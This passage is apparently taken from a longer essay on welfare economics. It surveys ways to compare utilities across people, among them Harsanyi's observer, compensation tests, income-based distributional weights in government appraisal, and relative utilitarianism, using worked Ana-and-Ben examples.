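Each person may have a different φ. If every φ is a straight line, this is Harsanyi's rule.

Suppose instead that the observer takes the square roots of Ana's and Ben's original numbers and averages them. Option A gives Ana 10 and Ben 1, which she values at 2.08, and option C gives them 0 and 10, which she values at 1.58. A coin toss between A and C gives Ana an expected utility of 5 and Ben 5.5, which she values at 2.29, so she prefers the coin toss to either option. Harsanyi's observer would never prefer the coin toss to both options, because she values it halfway between them. The square-root method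 accommodates an objection by the economist Peter Diamond, who thought that when two people have equal claims to something indivisible, it is fairer to give each of them a chance.

But after the coin toss, one of them still does much worse than the other. Suppose a compromise would give Ana 5 and Ben 5.5 for certain. The square-root observer is indifferent between the compromise and the coin toss, because each person's expected utility is the same under both. Marc Fleurbaey objected that anyone who dislikes inequality should prefer the compromise.

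Grant and colleagues therefore characterise a second kind of observer. For each final outcome, she finds the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages those levels, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. With square roots, the equal level is about 4.3 for A, 2.5 for C and 5.2 for the compromise. The coin toss averages about 3.4, so she prefers the compromise. She would still prefer it if it gave each person 0.1 less, even though both Ana and Ben would then prefer the coin toss. Caring about final inequality can therefore lead her to violate the Pareto principle for lotteries.

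If there are at least three people and their preferences are varied enough, only a utilitarian observer satisfies both sets of axioms. So anyone who wants to avoid Harsanyi's conclusion by this route has to give up one set. Giving up Harsanyi's treatment of imaginary chances seems reasonable. The chance of being Ana is meant to make the observer impartial, and the observer can be impartial without being as cautious about that chance as Ana is about real risks. The economist John Roemer goes further, arguing that devices like this reduce justice to rational prudence.

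The assumption of equal chances is also open to question. Rawls thought people behind a veil of ignorance would have no basis for assigning probabilities. Thibault Gajdos and Feriel Kandil studied an observer who knows nothing about the chances and considers every possible distribution. She ranks options by a weighted average of the utilitarian and Rawlsian criteria. Ruth would switch from C to A if she ranked options this way and gave the worst-off position more than about 29% of the weight.

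### Empathetic preferences and social evolution

People from the same society often agree about who gains more, even if no psychological law makes them agree. Binmore shares Harsanyi's view that rational ethics would have little content if we couldn't compare utilities. But in his books, including *Natural Justice*, he argues that people's agreement about who gains more comes from social evolution.

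Binmore calls extended preferences "empathetic preferences" and distinguishes them from sympathy. Ana can know that she would rather be Ben with his dinner than herself with hers, without caring whether Ben gets to eat. Like Harsanyi, Binmore assumes that someone who imagines being Ben adopts all of Ben's preferences. Each person's empathetic preferences then determine w, the rate of exchange between people's units of utility.

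Binmore's explanation begins with hunters sharing food. They don't know who will make tomorrow's kill, so they have a good reason to agree on shares in advance, and each has to consider being both the lucky and the unlucky one. Binmore suggests that people later extended this habit to disputes in which the roles were already fixed, by asking what they would agree to if they didn't know who they would be. To do that, they needed a rate of exchange between one person's utility and another's. People pick up the rates they see others using, and rates that serve their holders badly tend to die out. He looks for a stable point, which he calls an empathy equilibrium, where nobody would gain by acting as if they had a different rate. He concentrates on equilibria in which everyone has the same rate.

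This would explain why Ruth and Omar might agree if they grew up in the same village and disagree if they didn't. It fits Robbins's observation that assumptions about people's satisfactions vary with time and place. It also explains why such comparisons can be useful, since a group that already shares a rate can settle a new dispute quickly and without a fight.

But a rate that evolved in this way may have no moral authority. On Binmore's account, rates keep adjusting until the agreement people regard as fair is the one they would have reached by bargaining openly. Suppose a landowner can wait a year for a deal but a hungry labourer can't wait a week. The labourer will get little from bargaining, and over time both may come to use a rate that makes this small share look fair. Their agreement would be sincere, but it would be no evidence about whose gain was larger. In the same way, the castes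 in Robbins's example could come to agree that one of them feels everything ten times as strongly as the other.

Binmore accepts this consequence because he is trying to explain how people came to make moral judgements, not to justify them. A planner who adopts her society's rate can expect people to accept her decision, but she would need a separate argument that the rate treats Ana and Ben fairly.

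## Money as the common unit

Ana can't give Ben a unit of her utility, but she can give him money, and each of them can say how much money a change is worth to them. Suppose Ana earns $100,000 a year and Ben earns $20,000. The most Ana would pay to have option A instead of C is $3,000, and the most Ben would pay to have C instead of A is $450. These amounts are their willingness to pay. If we simply add the dollars, A comes out ahead by $2,550.

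### Compensation tests

Economists began to defend sums like this in 1939, as a way to give policy advice without comparing utilities. Harrod and Robbins had been arguing about Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846. The repeal let in cheap foreign grain, so landlords lost income and most other people gained. Robbins thought nobody could call it an improvement without comparing the landlords' losses with other people's gains. Nicholas Kaldor replied that the government could have taxed the people who gained, compensated the landlords in full, and still left some people better off and nobody worse off. He thought that whether to pay the landlords was a political question on which economists had no special authority. John Hicks defended a similar test in the same year.

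Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The move from C to A passes because Ana could pay Ben $500, which would leave him slightly better off than before and give her a change worth $3,000 to her. Hicks also asked whether the losers could bribe the winners to give up the change. Ben couldn't, because he would offer at most $450 and Ana would want about $3,000. Both tests only require each of them to judge how much money would offset the change in their own life, so nobody has to compare Ana's gain with Ben's loss.

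The problem is that the compensation is hypothetical. If Ana pays Ben, both of them prefer the result to C, so the Pareto principle is enough to rank it higher. If she doesn't pay, she is better off and Ben is worse off, and it doesn't help him that she could have paid. Amartya Sen therefore regarded compensation tests as unnecessary when the winners pay and unconvincing when they don't.

Hicks replied that if a society adopts every change that passes the compensation test, different people will gain on different occasions, and almost everyone will probably come out ahead in the long run. This seems plausible when the people who gain vary more or less at random. But willingness to pay depends on income, so a society that keeps choosing the option people will pay the most for in total will tend to choose what richer people want.

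### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found a problem that arises even if we accept hypothetical compensation. A change can pass the compensation test, and then undoing it can pass too.

Suppose Ana and Ben live on a farm that can follow either a bread plan, which yields 10 loaves and 4 cheeses, or a cheese plan, which yields 4 loaves and 10 cheeses. Ana likes a loaf as much as two cheeses, so we can score her share at 2 points per loaf and 1 per cheese. Ben likes a cheese as much as two loaves, so we can score his at 1 point per loaf and 2 per cheese. The scores only rank each person's own possible shares. The work each plan requires determines who gets what.

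| Plan | Ana gets | Ben gets | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread plan | 3 loaves | 7 loaves, 4 cheeses | 6 | 15 |
| Cheese plan | 4 loaves, 7 cheeses | 3 cheeses | 15 | 6 |
| Cheese plan, if Ana gives Ben her 7 cheeses | 4 loaves | 10 cheeses | 8 | 20 |
| Bread plan, if Ben gives Ana his 7 loaves | 10 loaves | 4 cheeses | 20 | 8 |

If the farm switches from bread to cheese, Ana wins and Ben loses. The switch passes the test because she could give him her 7 cheeses, and both would then be better off than under the bread plan, Ana with 8 instead of 6 and Ben with 20 instead of 15. If the farm makes the switch without any compensation and later switches back, Ben wins and Ana loses. Switching back also passes, because he could give her his 7 loaves, and both would then be better off than under the cheese plan, Ana with 20 instead of 15 and Ben with 8 instead of 6.

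This happens because the value of a plan depends on who is rich at the time. Under the bread plan, Ben has most of the food and prefers cheese. Under the cheese plan, Ana has most of the food and prefers bread. In each case, the other plan therefore comes out better in a test that starts from the current distribution.

Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. On the farm, neither switch meets this standard, so the double test gives no answer. The economist W. M. Gorman also pointed out in 1955 that each change in a series can pass the double test even though the combined change fails it.

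Reversals are less of a worry when the sums are small compared with people's incomes, as they are in the choice between A and C. Ana values A over C at about $3,000 whichever one she starts with, so moving back from A to C fails the test. But the result still depends on how much money each person has, which is the underlying problem.

### What a dollar is worth to whom

When a change raises someone's utility by a small amount, the most they would pay for it is roughly

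willingness to pay = gain in utility ÷ utility of an extra dollar.

Because an extra dollar adds less utility the richer a person is, the same gain in utility corresponds to more dollars for a rich person than for a poor one. Adding up dollars therefore gives more weight to each unit of a rich person's utility.

In the earlier example, a rich man has £100,000, a poor man has £4,000, and each man's utility is the square root of his income in thousands of pounds. At the margin, another £1,000 is worth 0.05 units to the rich man and 0.25 to the poor man. If we treat their pounds as equal, each unit of the rich man's utility counts five times as much as a unit of the poor man's. That would be right only if the rich man were five times as sensitive, like the higher caste in Robbins's example. So a planner who adds up pounds is still comparing the two men, in a way that few people would defend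 if she stated it openly.

In the change from C to A, Ana gains 10 of her lottery units and Ben loses 9 of his. She would pay $300 per unit and he would pay $50, so adding dollars sets w to 6. If Ana's income fell to Ben's level and she offered only $300 for the whole change, w would fall to 0.6 and C would have the higher total, even though she still ranked the four options and every lottery between them the same way.

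### Weighting dollars by income

The usual correction is to multiply each person's dollars by a distributional weight:

weight = (average income ÷ own income)^η.

The exponent η (eta), the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by 1%. If η is 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. If η is 1, its value is inversely proportional to income, so it is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. The square-root utilities of the rich man and the poor man have an η of 0.5.

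Suppose average income is $60,000 and η is 1.3. Ben's weight is about 4.17 and Ana's is about 0.51, so a dollar to him counts about 8.1 times as much as a dollar to her. His $450 becomes about $1,880 and her $3,000 becomes about $1,540, so C wins. Average income doesn't affect this comparison, because the ratio of their weights depends only on the ratio of their incomes. It does matter if we compare their weighted gains with an unweighted cost.

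| η | Value of a dollar to Ben relative to Ana | w | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | A |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | A |
| 1 | 5 | 1.2 | A |
| 1.3 | 8.1 | 0.74 | C |
| 1.4 | 9.5 | 0.63 | C |
| 1.5 | 11.2 | 0.54 | C |

The result changes at an η of about 1.18, which is well within the range of published estimates.

These weights also assume that everyone has the same utility function. If two people have the same income, their dollars count equally, even if one of them is disabled and has to spend much of her income on care. Robbins would have recognised this as the old convention that everyone has an equal capacity for satisfaction.

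### How governments use the weights

*The Green Book 2026* (HM Treasury, 2026) is the British finance ministry's guide for officials on comparing the costs and benefits of public projects. To weight a gain to a group, officials divide the median income of the whole population by the group's median income and raise the result to the power of 1.3. They first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children. If the national median were £36,000, a gain of £1,000 would count as about £1,690 for a group with a median of £24,000 and about £410 for a group with a median of £72,000.

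Officials don't have to weight every appraisal, but when they do, they must also show the unweighted figures so that ministers can see what difference the weights make. Officials can also test how the result changes if they have misjudged the group's income.

The figure of 1.3 matches a 2008 estimate by Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell, who used large surveys to measure how reported happiness rises with income. Their method treats equal steps on a happiness scale as equal steps in utility, so Bond and Lang's objection about how people space their answers applies to it. Ben Groom and David Maddison later combined several techniques and estimated 1.5.

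The Treasury uses a different elasticity, 1.0, in its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which covers how much less to count benefits that arrive in later years. Part of the reason for discounting is that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them. In the simplest model, this is the same elasticity applied to people living at different times instead of people with different incomes today. With an elasticity of 1.0, Ana gets A, but with 1.3, Ben gets C.

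It can also be hard to work out who benefits. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) reviews a method for weighting the benefits of transport projects and considers how benefits in one market pass into others. For example, a faster train might save time for tenants on low incomes, whose landlords then raise the rent. If officials weight the time savings by the tenants' incomes, they give a high weight to money that ends up with the landlords.

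In the United States, the main guidance for analysing regulations is Circular A-4, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget first issued in 2003. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced it with a version that let agencies apply weights based on median income and an elasticity of 1.4. With a median household income of $75,000, the weight would be about 4.7 for a household on $25,000 and less than 0.03 for one on $1 million. The new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025) was written by someone who worked at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024 and helped to produce the first weighted analysis in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

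President Trump's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025) ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version, which OMB had done by February 2025. Agencies may still describe who gains and who loses, but the 2003 circular gives them no weights to apply.

According to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025), most of the experts whom the government asked to review the draft thought its changes on distribution were ill-advised. A common argument is that projects justified by distributional weights are an inefficient way to help poor people. Suppose taxpayers on the median income would pay $80,000 for a flood barrier that saves a $25,000 house belonging to a family with an income of $25,000. With a weight of 4.7, saving the house counts as more than $116,000, so the barrier passes the cost-benefit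 test. But if the taxpayers gave the family $50,000 in cash instead, both sides would be better off.

This is a good reason to give the family cash if anyone is prepared to do it. If nobody is, the barrier may still be better than nothing, and the critics are relying on a hypothetical payment, as Kaldor did. Cash transfers also cost more than the family receives, because taxes discourage some work and saving. If getting $1 to the family costs taxpayers $1.50, a project is a wasteful way to help when it costs them more than $1.50 for each dollar of benefit, provided the cash is a real alternative.

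The 2023 circular exempted reductions in the risk of death from its income weights. US agencies put the same value on preventing any death, about $12 million in 2022 prices, although rich people generally pay more than poor people for the same reduction in risk. Using one figure for everyone already gives extra weight to poor people's dollars. If agencies had applied the income weights as well, preventing the death of someone with an income of $25,000 would have counted for 4.7 times as much as preventing the death of someone with the median income.

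Unweighted analysis also gives odd results when a rule's whole purpose is to move money, because one person's loss cancels out another's gain and only the administrative costs remain. Leiserson (2026), in *Reforming regulation*, gives the example of measures against tax avoidance by large partnerships, which the US Treasury announced in 2024 and expected to raise over $100 billion in ten years. When the Trump administration proposed reversing one part of them, its analysis didn't count the lost tax revenue and concluded that the only economic effect would be to save businesses $163 million in compliance costs. Leiserson would exempt such rules from formal cost–benefit analysis instead of weighting them, and reports that about half of the rules under White House review between 2002 and 2023 were of this kind.

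HM Treasury treats transfers similarly. In headline totals, officials can either enter a transfer as a cost and an equal benefit or leave it out, but they must include it when they analyse how a proposal affects different groups.

### Equal value at the poverty line

Distributional weights use one elasticity for everyone, but people differ in how much they dislike risk, and a utilitarian who uses lottery utilities has to account for those differences. Fleurbaey and Zuber propose rescaling each person's lottery utility for consumption so that an extra dollar at the poverty line is worth the same to everyone.

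The argument for this rule starts from the idea that anyone below the poverty line should have priority over anyone above it. Suppose that at the line, an extra dollar were worth more to Ana than to Ben. If Ana were just above the line and Ben just below it, a dollar would still be worth more to Ana, so moving one from her to him would lower total utility. To avoid this for every pair of people, an extra dollar at the line must be worth the same to everyone. If everyone is averse to risk, this condition is also sufficient, because a dollar is then worth more to anyone below the line than to anyone above it.

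The arithmetic is simple when a person's aversion to risk has a standard form, in which it stays constant relative to their consumption. If z is the poverty line, c is the person's consumption and η is now that person's own degree of risk aversion, an extra dollar counts as

(z ÷ c)^η.

This resembles the formula for distributional weights, but with the poverty line instead of average income and a different exponent for each person. At half the poverty line, a dollar gets a weight of 4 for a cautious person with an η of 2 and about 1.4 for a bold person with an η of 0.5. At twice the line, the weights are 0.25 and about 0.71. So a more cautious person gets more priority below the poverty line and less above it.

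Fleurbaey and Zuber contrast this with zero-one scaling, under which the effect of caution on priority can vary from one pair of people to the next. Their second argument doesn't require everyone to be averse to risk. They think of risk aversion as a burden, so if two people face the same prospects, the more cautious one is worse off. If everyone's utility has the same level and slope at the poverty line, the more cautious person has lower utility at every other level of consumption. This matters when we compare societies with different members, because we can't do so using only the gains and losses of existing people.

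The rule brings everyone up to the poverty line when resources allow, and otherwise gives nobody more than the line. But it can be harsh when resources are short. If the cautious person gets 80% of the poverty line, the bold person must get only about 41% for an extra dollar to count equally for both. A planner who divides scarce food this way relies heavily on the assumption that people who accept more risk also suffer less from poverty. Sen and Weymark's doubt about lottery utilities applies to this assumption.

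The result also depends on where we draw the poverty line. Suppose Ana's risk aversion is 1.2 and Ben's is 1. With the line at $15,000, a dollar to Ben counts about 7.3 times as much as a dollar to Ana, so w is 0.82 and C wins. With the line at $30,000, the factor is about 6.4, so w is 0.94 and A wins. Governments draw poverty lines for other purposes, such as deciding who qualifies for benefits, and may have no good reason to prefer either figure for comparing Ana with Ben.

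### A commodity that needn't exist

An extra dollar isn't worth the same to everyone at every income, so money can't be a common unit without weights. Caradonna and Raines look for a shared unit in people's preferences. This unit can be more abstract than money, and they call it a virtual commodity, meaning a rule for changing any situation by a chosen amount. Adding zero units leaves the situation unchanged, and adding 2 units and then 3 has the same effect as adding 5. Examples include giving everyone an extra dollar and increasing everything that everyone consumes by 1%.

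A virtual commodity is a unit for someone's utility if, in every situation x,

utility of (x plus t units of the commodity) = utility of x + t,

so long as adding that much is possible. Any one person's utility function has some unit of this kind. The utilities of several people are comparable, in Caradonna and Raines's sense, when a single virtual commodity is a unit for all of them.

Some combinations of utility functions have no common unit. Suppose Ana's utility is her consumption and Ben's is the square of the same consumption, so they have identical preferences. A change that adds 1 to Ana's utility raises Ben's by 3 if consumption was 1 and by 21 if it was 10, so no commodity can always add the same amount to both. A common unit is also impossible if people's preferences conflict so completely that no change would please everyone.

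Ana and Ben both prefer certain lotteries over A and C to D, so both would value a commodity that moves probability from D to one of those lotteries. If the lottery gives a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C, moving 10 percentage points raises Ana's expected utility by 0.1 and Ben's by 0.13. If we treat these gains as equal, one of Ana's units is worth 1.3 of Ben's, so w is 1.3 and A wins. If the lottery instead gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C, the same move raises Ana's expected utility by 0.2 and Ben's by 0.04, so w is 0.2 and C wins.

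Both commodities satisfy the definition. As the chance of A in the lottery rises from just over 20% to just under 44%, w falls from as large as we like to almost zero. So for Ana and Ben, requiring a common unit doesn't narrow down w at all. Caradonna and Raines make this point in general, and explain the free weights in Harsanyi's theorem as a free choice of virtual commodity.

They show that other familiar rules differ from Harsanyi's sum in the same way. Their example is a group of people who face lotteries over sums of money and all prefer more money to less, so everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes:

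- If a unit of the commodity moves some fixed amount of probability from one set of prizes to another, and everyone likes the move, the total is a Harsanyi sum with particular weights.
- If the move is from the worst prize to the best, everyone's utility has the same range and the total is the one that zero-one scaling gives.
- If a unit multiplies the chance of every prize except the worst by the same factor, each person's utility is the logarithm of their gain over the worst prize. Adding logarithms ranks options in the same way as multiplying the gains, which is the Nash rule.

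For a group with sufficiently varied preferences, these commodities and combinations of them are the only common units. So a planner who wants each person's number to be in the same unit can't take people's lottery utilities, apply some other curve to them and add up the results. Critics of Harsanyi have often called his choice of lottery utilities arbitrary, but Caradonna and Raines give a reason for treating those utilities and their logarithms as special.

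### Two taxes that raise the same revenue

Economists sometimes account for price differences by adding up "money metrics". A household's money metric is the income it would need, at some fixed reference prices, to live as well as it does now. Although every household's figure is in dollars at the same prices, Caradonna and Raines give an example in which money metrics are not a common unit, and in which using them changes the choice between two tax reforms.

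To put the example in dollars, suppose three households divide their income between fuel and food, and the government needs to raise $1,000 from a small tax on one of the two goods.

| Household | Income | Spending on fuel | Spending on food | Loss from the fuel tax | Loss from the food tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $87 | $471 |
| Second | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $217 | $294 |
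| Third | $100,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | $696 | $235 |

The two taxes cost the same in unweighted dollars. In this example, the households' utilities have a common unit, a proportional increase in everything they consume, so a loss of 1% of income counts the same for each household. This is equivalent to using distributional weights with an elasticity of 1. The three households' percentage losses add up to 1.30% under the fuel tax and 1.76% under the food tax, so the planner should tax fuel.

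If the reference prices instead make fuel cost twice as much as food, a household that spends most of its income on fuel would need a much larger income at those prices to live as it does now. Each dollar the third household loses therefore counts as $1.67, compared with $1.33 for the second and $1.11 for the first. The total loss is about $1,546 from the fuel tax and $1,307 from the food tax, so the planner should tax food. The richest household now has the most weight per dollar, only because it likes fuel and the chosen reference price of fuel is high.

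Caradonna and Raines call the sum of money metrics incoherent in this case, because no virtual commodity adds the same amount to all three. Someone could still defend the sum on ethical grounds, but would have to state those grounds, since expressing every figure in dollars isn't enough to justify adding them.

A common unit in their sense is a reason to treat people's gains as if they were on one scale, not evidence about how much anyone enjoys them. Suppose Ana and her neighbour have the same preferences, but her neighbour feels every pleasure and pain a thousand times as strongly, as in Jevons's example. Any virtual commodity that is a unit for both of them gives them the same utilities, apart from a constant, because the unit depends only on their preferences. A planner who uses it will count the same meal as an equal gain for each of them. The planner loses nothing by this if Harsanyi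 is right that such hidden differences are gratuitous, but if they exist, this method can't detect them.

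## Scaling everyone from zero to one

A planner who knows only Ana's and Ben's choices between lotteries can still put them on one scale, by giving each person's worst option the number 0 and each person's best option the number 1. The formula is

zero-one utility of an option = (its utility − the person's lowest utility) ÷ (the person's highest utility − the person's lowest utility).

Ben's utilities run from 0 for B to 10 for C, so A becomes 0.1 and D becomes 0.6. Ana's also run from 0 to 10.

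| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A has the highest sum. Both ranges are 10 units wide, so w is 1. If we had doubled all of Ana's utilities first, the formula would have divided them by 20 and given the same column, so the arbitrary choice of units no longer affects the result. The rule that ranks options by this sum is called relative utilitarianism.

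Each number is also a chance of getting the person's best option instead of the worst. For example, Ben considers D as good as a 60% chance of his best option and a 40% chance of his worst. Moving from C to A is therefore equivalent to lowering Ben's chance by 90 percentage points and raising Ana's by 100. A wins if a percentage point matters equally to both of them, but their choices can't show whether it does.

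Options B and C make this assumption easier to see. B is Ana's best option and Ben's worst, and C is Ben's best and Ana's worst, so zero-one scaling always ties them. Conversely, if a planner adds up weighted utilities and thinks B and C are equally good, she must set w to 1, because the weighted sums are 10w for B and 10 for C. She then has to choose A, which is better than B for Ben and no worse for Ana. So anyone defending the rule has to give a planner a reason to accept the tie.

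### A proof from impartiality

The simplest complete proof is in Karni and Weymark's *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (2024). They start from Harsanyi's theorem, in which the planner's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, but the weights are undetermined. They measure how strongly someone prefers one lottery to another by the difference in that person's zero-one utility. Their impartiality axiom then requires the planner to be indifferent between two lotteries if only two people care which one happens and their preferences are opposite and equally strong.

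This ties B and C immediately if Ana and Ben are the only people. In a larger group, other people may care about B and C too, so the proof must construct a suitable pair of lotteries. It assumes that for each person there are two lotteries that only she has a preference between. Suppose only Ana cares whether the group gets lottery p or q, and she prefers p by 0.2. Only Ben cares whether it gets r or s, and he prefers r by 0.1.

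1. Replace p with a coin toss between p and q. Ana prefers this to q by only 0.1, which matches the strength of Ben's preference.
2. Let lottery X give that coin toss or s, with equal chances. Let lottery Y give q or r, with equal chances. Ana prefers X to Y by 0.05, Ben prefers Y to X by 0.05, and nobody else cares.
3. By impartiality, the planner is indifferent between X and Y.
4. By Harsanyi's theorem, the difference in value between X and Y is 0.05 times Ana's weight minus 0.05 times Ben's weight. This has to be zero, so their weights are equal.
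5. The same steps work for any two people, so everyone has the same weight and the planner ranks options by the plain sum.

Impartiality makes the weights equal, but the result depends just as much on how we measure strength. If we measured it by willingness to pay, using the dollar amounts in the last section, the same axiom would give w = 6.

Karni and Weymark say that their measure is a normative judgement. They argue that differences in probability are a natural measure of strength, that lottery utilities make calculations simple, and that if two people's claims are equal and opposite, they remain so when we dilute both lotteries in the same way. They concede that all three arguments are contentious. The last two also support lottery utilities with any end points, so they don't show that everyone's range should be equally wide. To justify equal ranges, Karni and Weymark rely on the ethical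 postulate Robbins defended in 1938, that we should treat people as equally capable of satisfaction.

### Other arguments for the tie

Karni had derived the same rule in 1998 from a comparison of levels. He assumed that two people are equally well off if they have the same chance of getting their best option and otherwise get their worst. Suppose Ana has a 60% chance of her best option and Ben has a 30% chance of his, and they trade chances. Karni argued that an impartial observer should be indifferent between the situations before and after the trade, which again makes the weights equal. His assumption was stronger than Karni and Weymark's because it compares levels of well-being, while adding utilities requires comparing only gains and losses.

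Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, considers how a society should divide its resources. A dictatorship here means giving everything to one person, and the key axiom is that this is equally bad whoever the person is. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, each person's weight must be the inverse of her utility from having everything. Suppose Ana's utility is the square root of the number of loaves she gets, and Ben's is the number he gets. With 9 loaves, their highest possible utilities are 3 and 9, so w, Ana's weight divided by Ben's, is 3. With 16 loaves, their highest possible utilities are 4 and 16, so w is 4. This means w can change when the society gets richer, even if nobody's preferences change.

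The axiom is attractive when both people want the same bread, but less obvious for B and C, because getting one's way matters more to some people than to others.

Other authors start from Arrow's conditions and weaken independence, which together with the other conditions makes every rule dictatorial. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) opens by arguing that any comparison of preference strength must violate independence. To judge whether Ana prefers x to y more strongly than Ben prefers y to x, we have to know how each of them ranks x and y against other options. Dhillon and Mertens therefore let the collective ranking depend on the intensity of people's preferences, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies their weakened conditions.

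Dhillon and Mertens still allow the planner to ignore redundant options. An option is redundant if some lottery over the other options is exactly as good for everybody. A fifth option that gave Ana 5 and Ben 5.5 would be redundant, since a coin toss between A and C gives them the same utilities. The idea, as Börgers and Choo (2017) explain in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, is that only the combinations of utilities a group can reach should matter, and a redundant option adds no new ones. Dhillon and Mertens also need a continuity condition. Without it, a planner could make Ana's weight depend on how many other people share her preferences.

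Börgers and Choo's own derivation is about what a planner's choices reveal. Suppose we watch a planner who respects the Pareto principle, and work out how many percentage points of Ben's chance of his best option she would give up to raise Ana's by one point. Börgers and Choo put three conditions on this rate of exchange:

- **Separability.** The rate between Ana and Ben depends only on their own preferences. The planner can't give Ana extra weight because her tastes are unusual in the group.
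- **Invariance.** Suppose everyone except Ana is indifferent between three options, and Ana ranks one of them between the other two. If she changes her mind about how good the middle one is, but it stays in the middle, the rate doesn't change.
- **Anonymity.** The planner treats everyone symmetrically.

Invariance is a much stronger condition than it looks. Suppose Ana's zero-one utilities for options a to e are 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. We change them one at a time, raising c to 1, lowering a to 0.1 and b to 0, then raising e to 0.2 and d to 0.5. At every step, some other option is at the top of her scale and another is at the bottom, so invariance keeps her weight the same. By the end her tastes are very different, but her weight hasn't changed. A planner who satisfies invariance therefore can't discount people whose tastes she disapproves of. She also can't scale people's utilities by their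 spread, because moving a middle option changes the spread.

The theorem requires at least three people, more than six times as many options as people, and a restricted set of possible preferences in which no two people ever want exactly the same thing. Börgers and Choo present it as a description of a planner's behaviour and don't argue that she ought to behave this way.

### Scaling by the menu or by the whole setting

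So far we have scaled Ana's and Ben's utilities over four options without explaining why we use those four. Peitler and Schlag distinguish between the menu, meaning the options now available, and the setting, meaning every option that could arise. They show that Arrow's theorem relies on two restrictions. The planner must ignore people's preferences about options outside the menu, and her ranking of two options must not change when other options are added to the menu or removed from it. Relaxing either restriction slightly makes a reasonable rule possible.

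They relax each restriction only for options that aren't comparable to the others. An option is comparable if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the other options. The lottery can differ from person to person. D is comparable, because Ana and Ben are each indifferent between D and some lottery over their own best and worst options. It isn't redundant, because no single lottery over the other three options matches D for both of them. B isn't comparable, because Ben ranks it below every other option.

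Both theorems assume that the planner ranks lotteries according to expected utility theory, respects the Pareto principle and treats people anonymously. They differ in the remaining conditions:

- **Scaling by the menu.** The planner ignores preferences about options outside the menu. Removing a comparable option from the menu never changes how she ranks the rest, but removing another kind of option may. The only rule that meets these conditions is the sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1 over the menu.
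- **Scaling by the setting.** Changes to the menu never affect the planner's ranking. She may ignore preferences about an option outside the menu if it is comparable, but not otherwise. The only rule that meets these conditions is the sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1 over the whole setting.

For n people, the theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible options. If there are fewer than 2n + 1, other rules meet the same conditions.

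The example of Ana and Ben shows the main step in the proof of the menu theorem. Suppose the menu contains only B and C, and the planner prefers B. By anonymity, the planner would still prefer B if Ana and Ben swapped preferences. But B would then be Ben's favourite and Ana's worst option, as C is now. Peitler and Schlag derive from their other conditions that the names of the options don't matter either, so the planner must prefer C now. This is a contradiction, and the same argument rules out a preference for C, so the planner is indifferent. Adding A and D to the menu doesn't change this, because both are comparable. So B and C tie, and w is 1.

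Arguing for the tie this way is better than assuming it, since the argument doesn't use a measure of strength of feeling. But it relies on the claim that adding comparable options changes nothing. Someone who thinks the positions of A and D are evidence of how strongly Ana and Ben feel would reject that claim.

The two rules can disagree about urgent matters. Pearce's kindergarten example is a choice between giving four children an extra toy each (option x) and curing the fifth child's fatal illness (option y). Peitler and Schlag add four options that cannot actually be chosen. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and everyone else gets 1001 toys, as the four do under x. Suppose all five children get 1000 toys under y, and that on each child's utility scale this is 99.9% of the way from dying to living with 1001 toys.

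| Scale | Sum for x | Sum for y |
|---|---|---|
| Menu (x and y only) | 4 × 1 + 0 = 4 | 4 × 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Whole setting | 4 × 1 + 0 = 4 | 5 × 0.999 = 4.995 |

Scaling by the setting saves the fifth child, but scaling by the menu doesn't, because when there are only two options, everyone's favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0, which makes the rule a majority vote. It can therefore produce cycles, a familiar problem with majority votes. If three people rank the options x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, a planner deciding between two at a time chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x.

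Scaling by the setting avoids such cycles, but the result depends on options nobody can choose. In the same way, Ana's weight fell under Hausman's rule when she read about a more wonderful way of life.

Peitler and Schlag recommend scaling by the setting for public policy, where a government often makes a series of yes-or-no decisions that ought to be consistent. They recommend scaling by the menu for bargaining, where they think fairness depends on what people can achieve together, and for cases where we know nothing about preferences outside the menu. They warn that a planner who could choose a different context each time could justify almost any decision, so they advise keeping to one of these two rules. Under setting scaling, she still has to decide what counts as possible.

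### The end points

Both versions need everyone to have a best and a worst option. If Ana is indifferent between all the options, her highest and lowest utilities are the same, and the formula divides by zero. Peitler and Schlag give her 0 for everything, which is harmless because she doesn't care what happens. Utility without a limit is a more serious problem. For example, if Ben always values another $1,000 as much as the last, no sum of money is his best outcome, and we have to impose a limit or use the menu.

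*Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) reviews how earlier authors chose the end points. Dhillon and Mertens wanted the set of options to be broad enough to include each person's best and worst among everything possible. Other economists have assumed an outcome that is worst for everyone, such as the whole society dying. If the planner uses that outcome as the bottom of everyone's scale, the result depends heavily on how much each person fears death, even when the planner is deciding where to put a bus stop.

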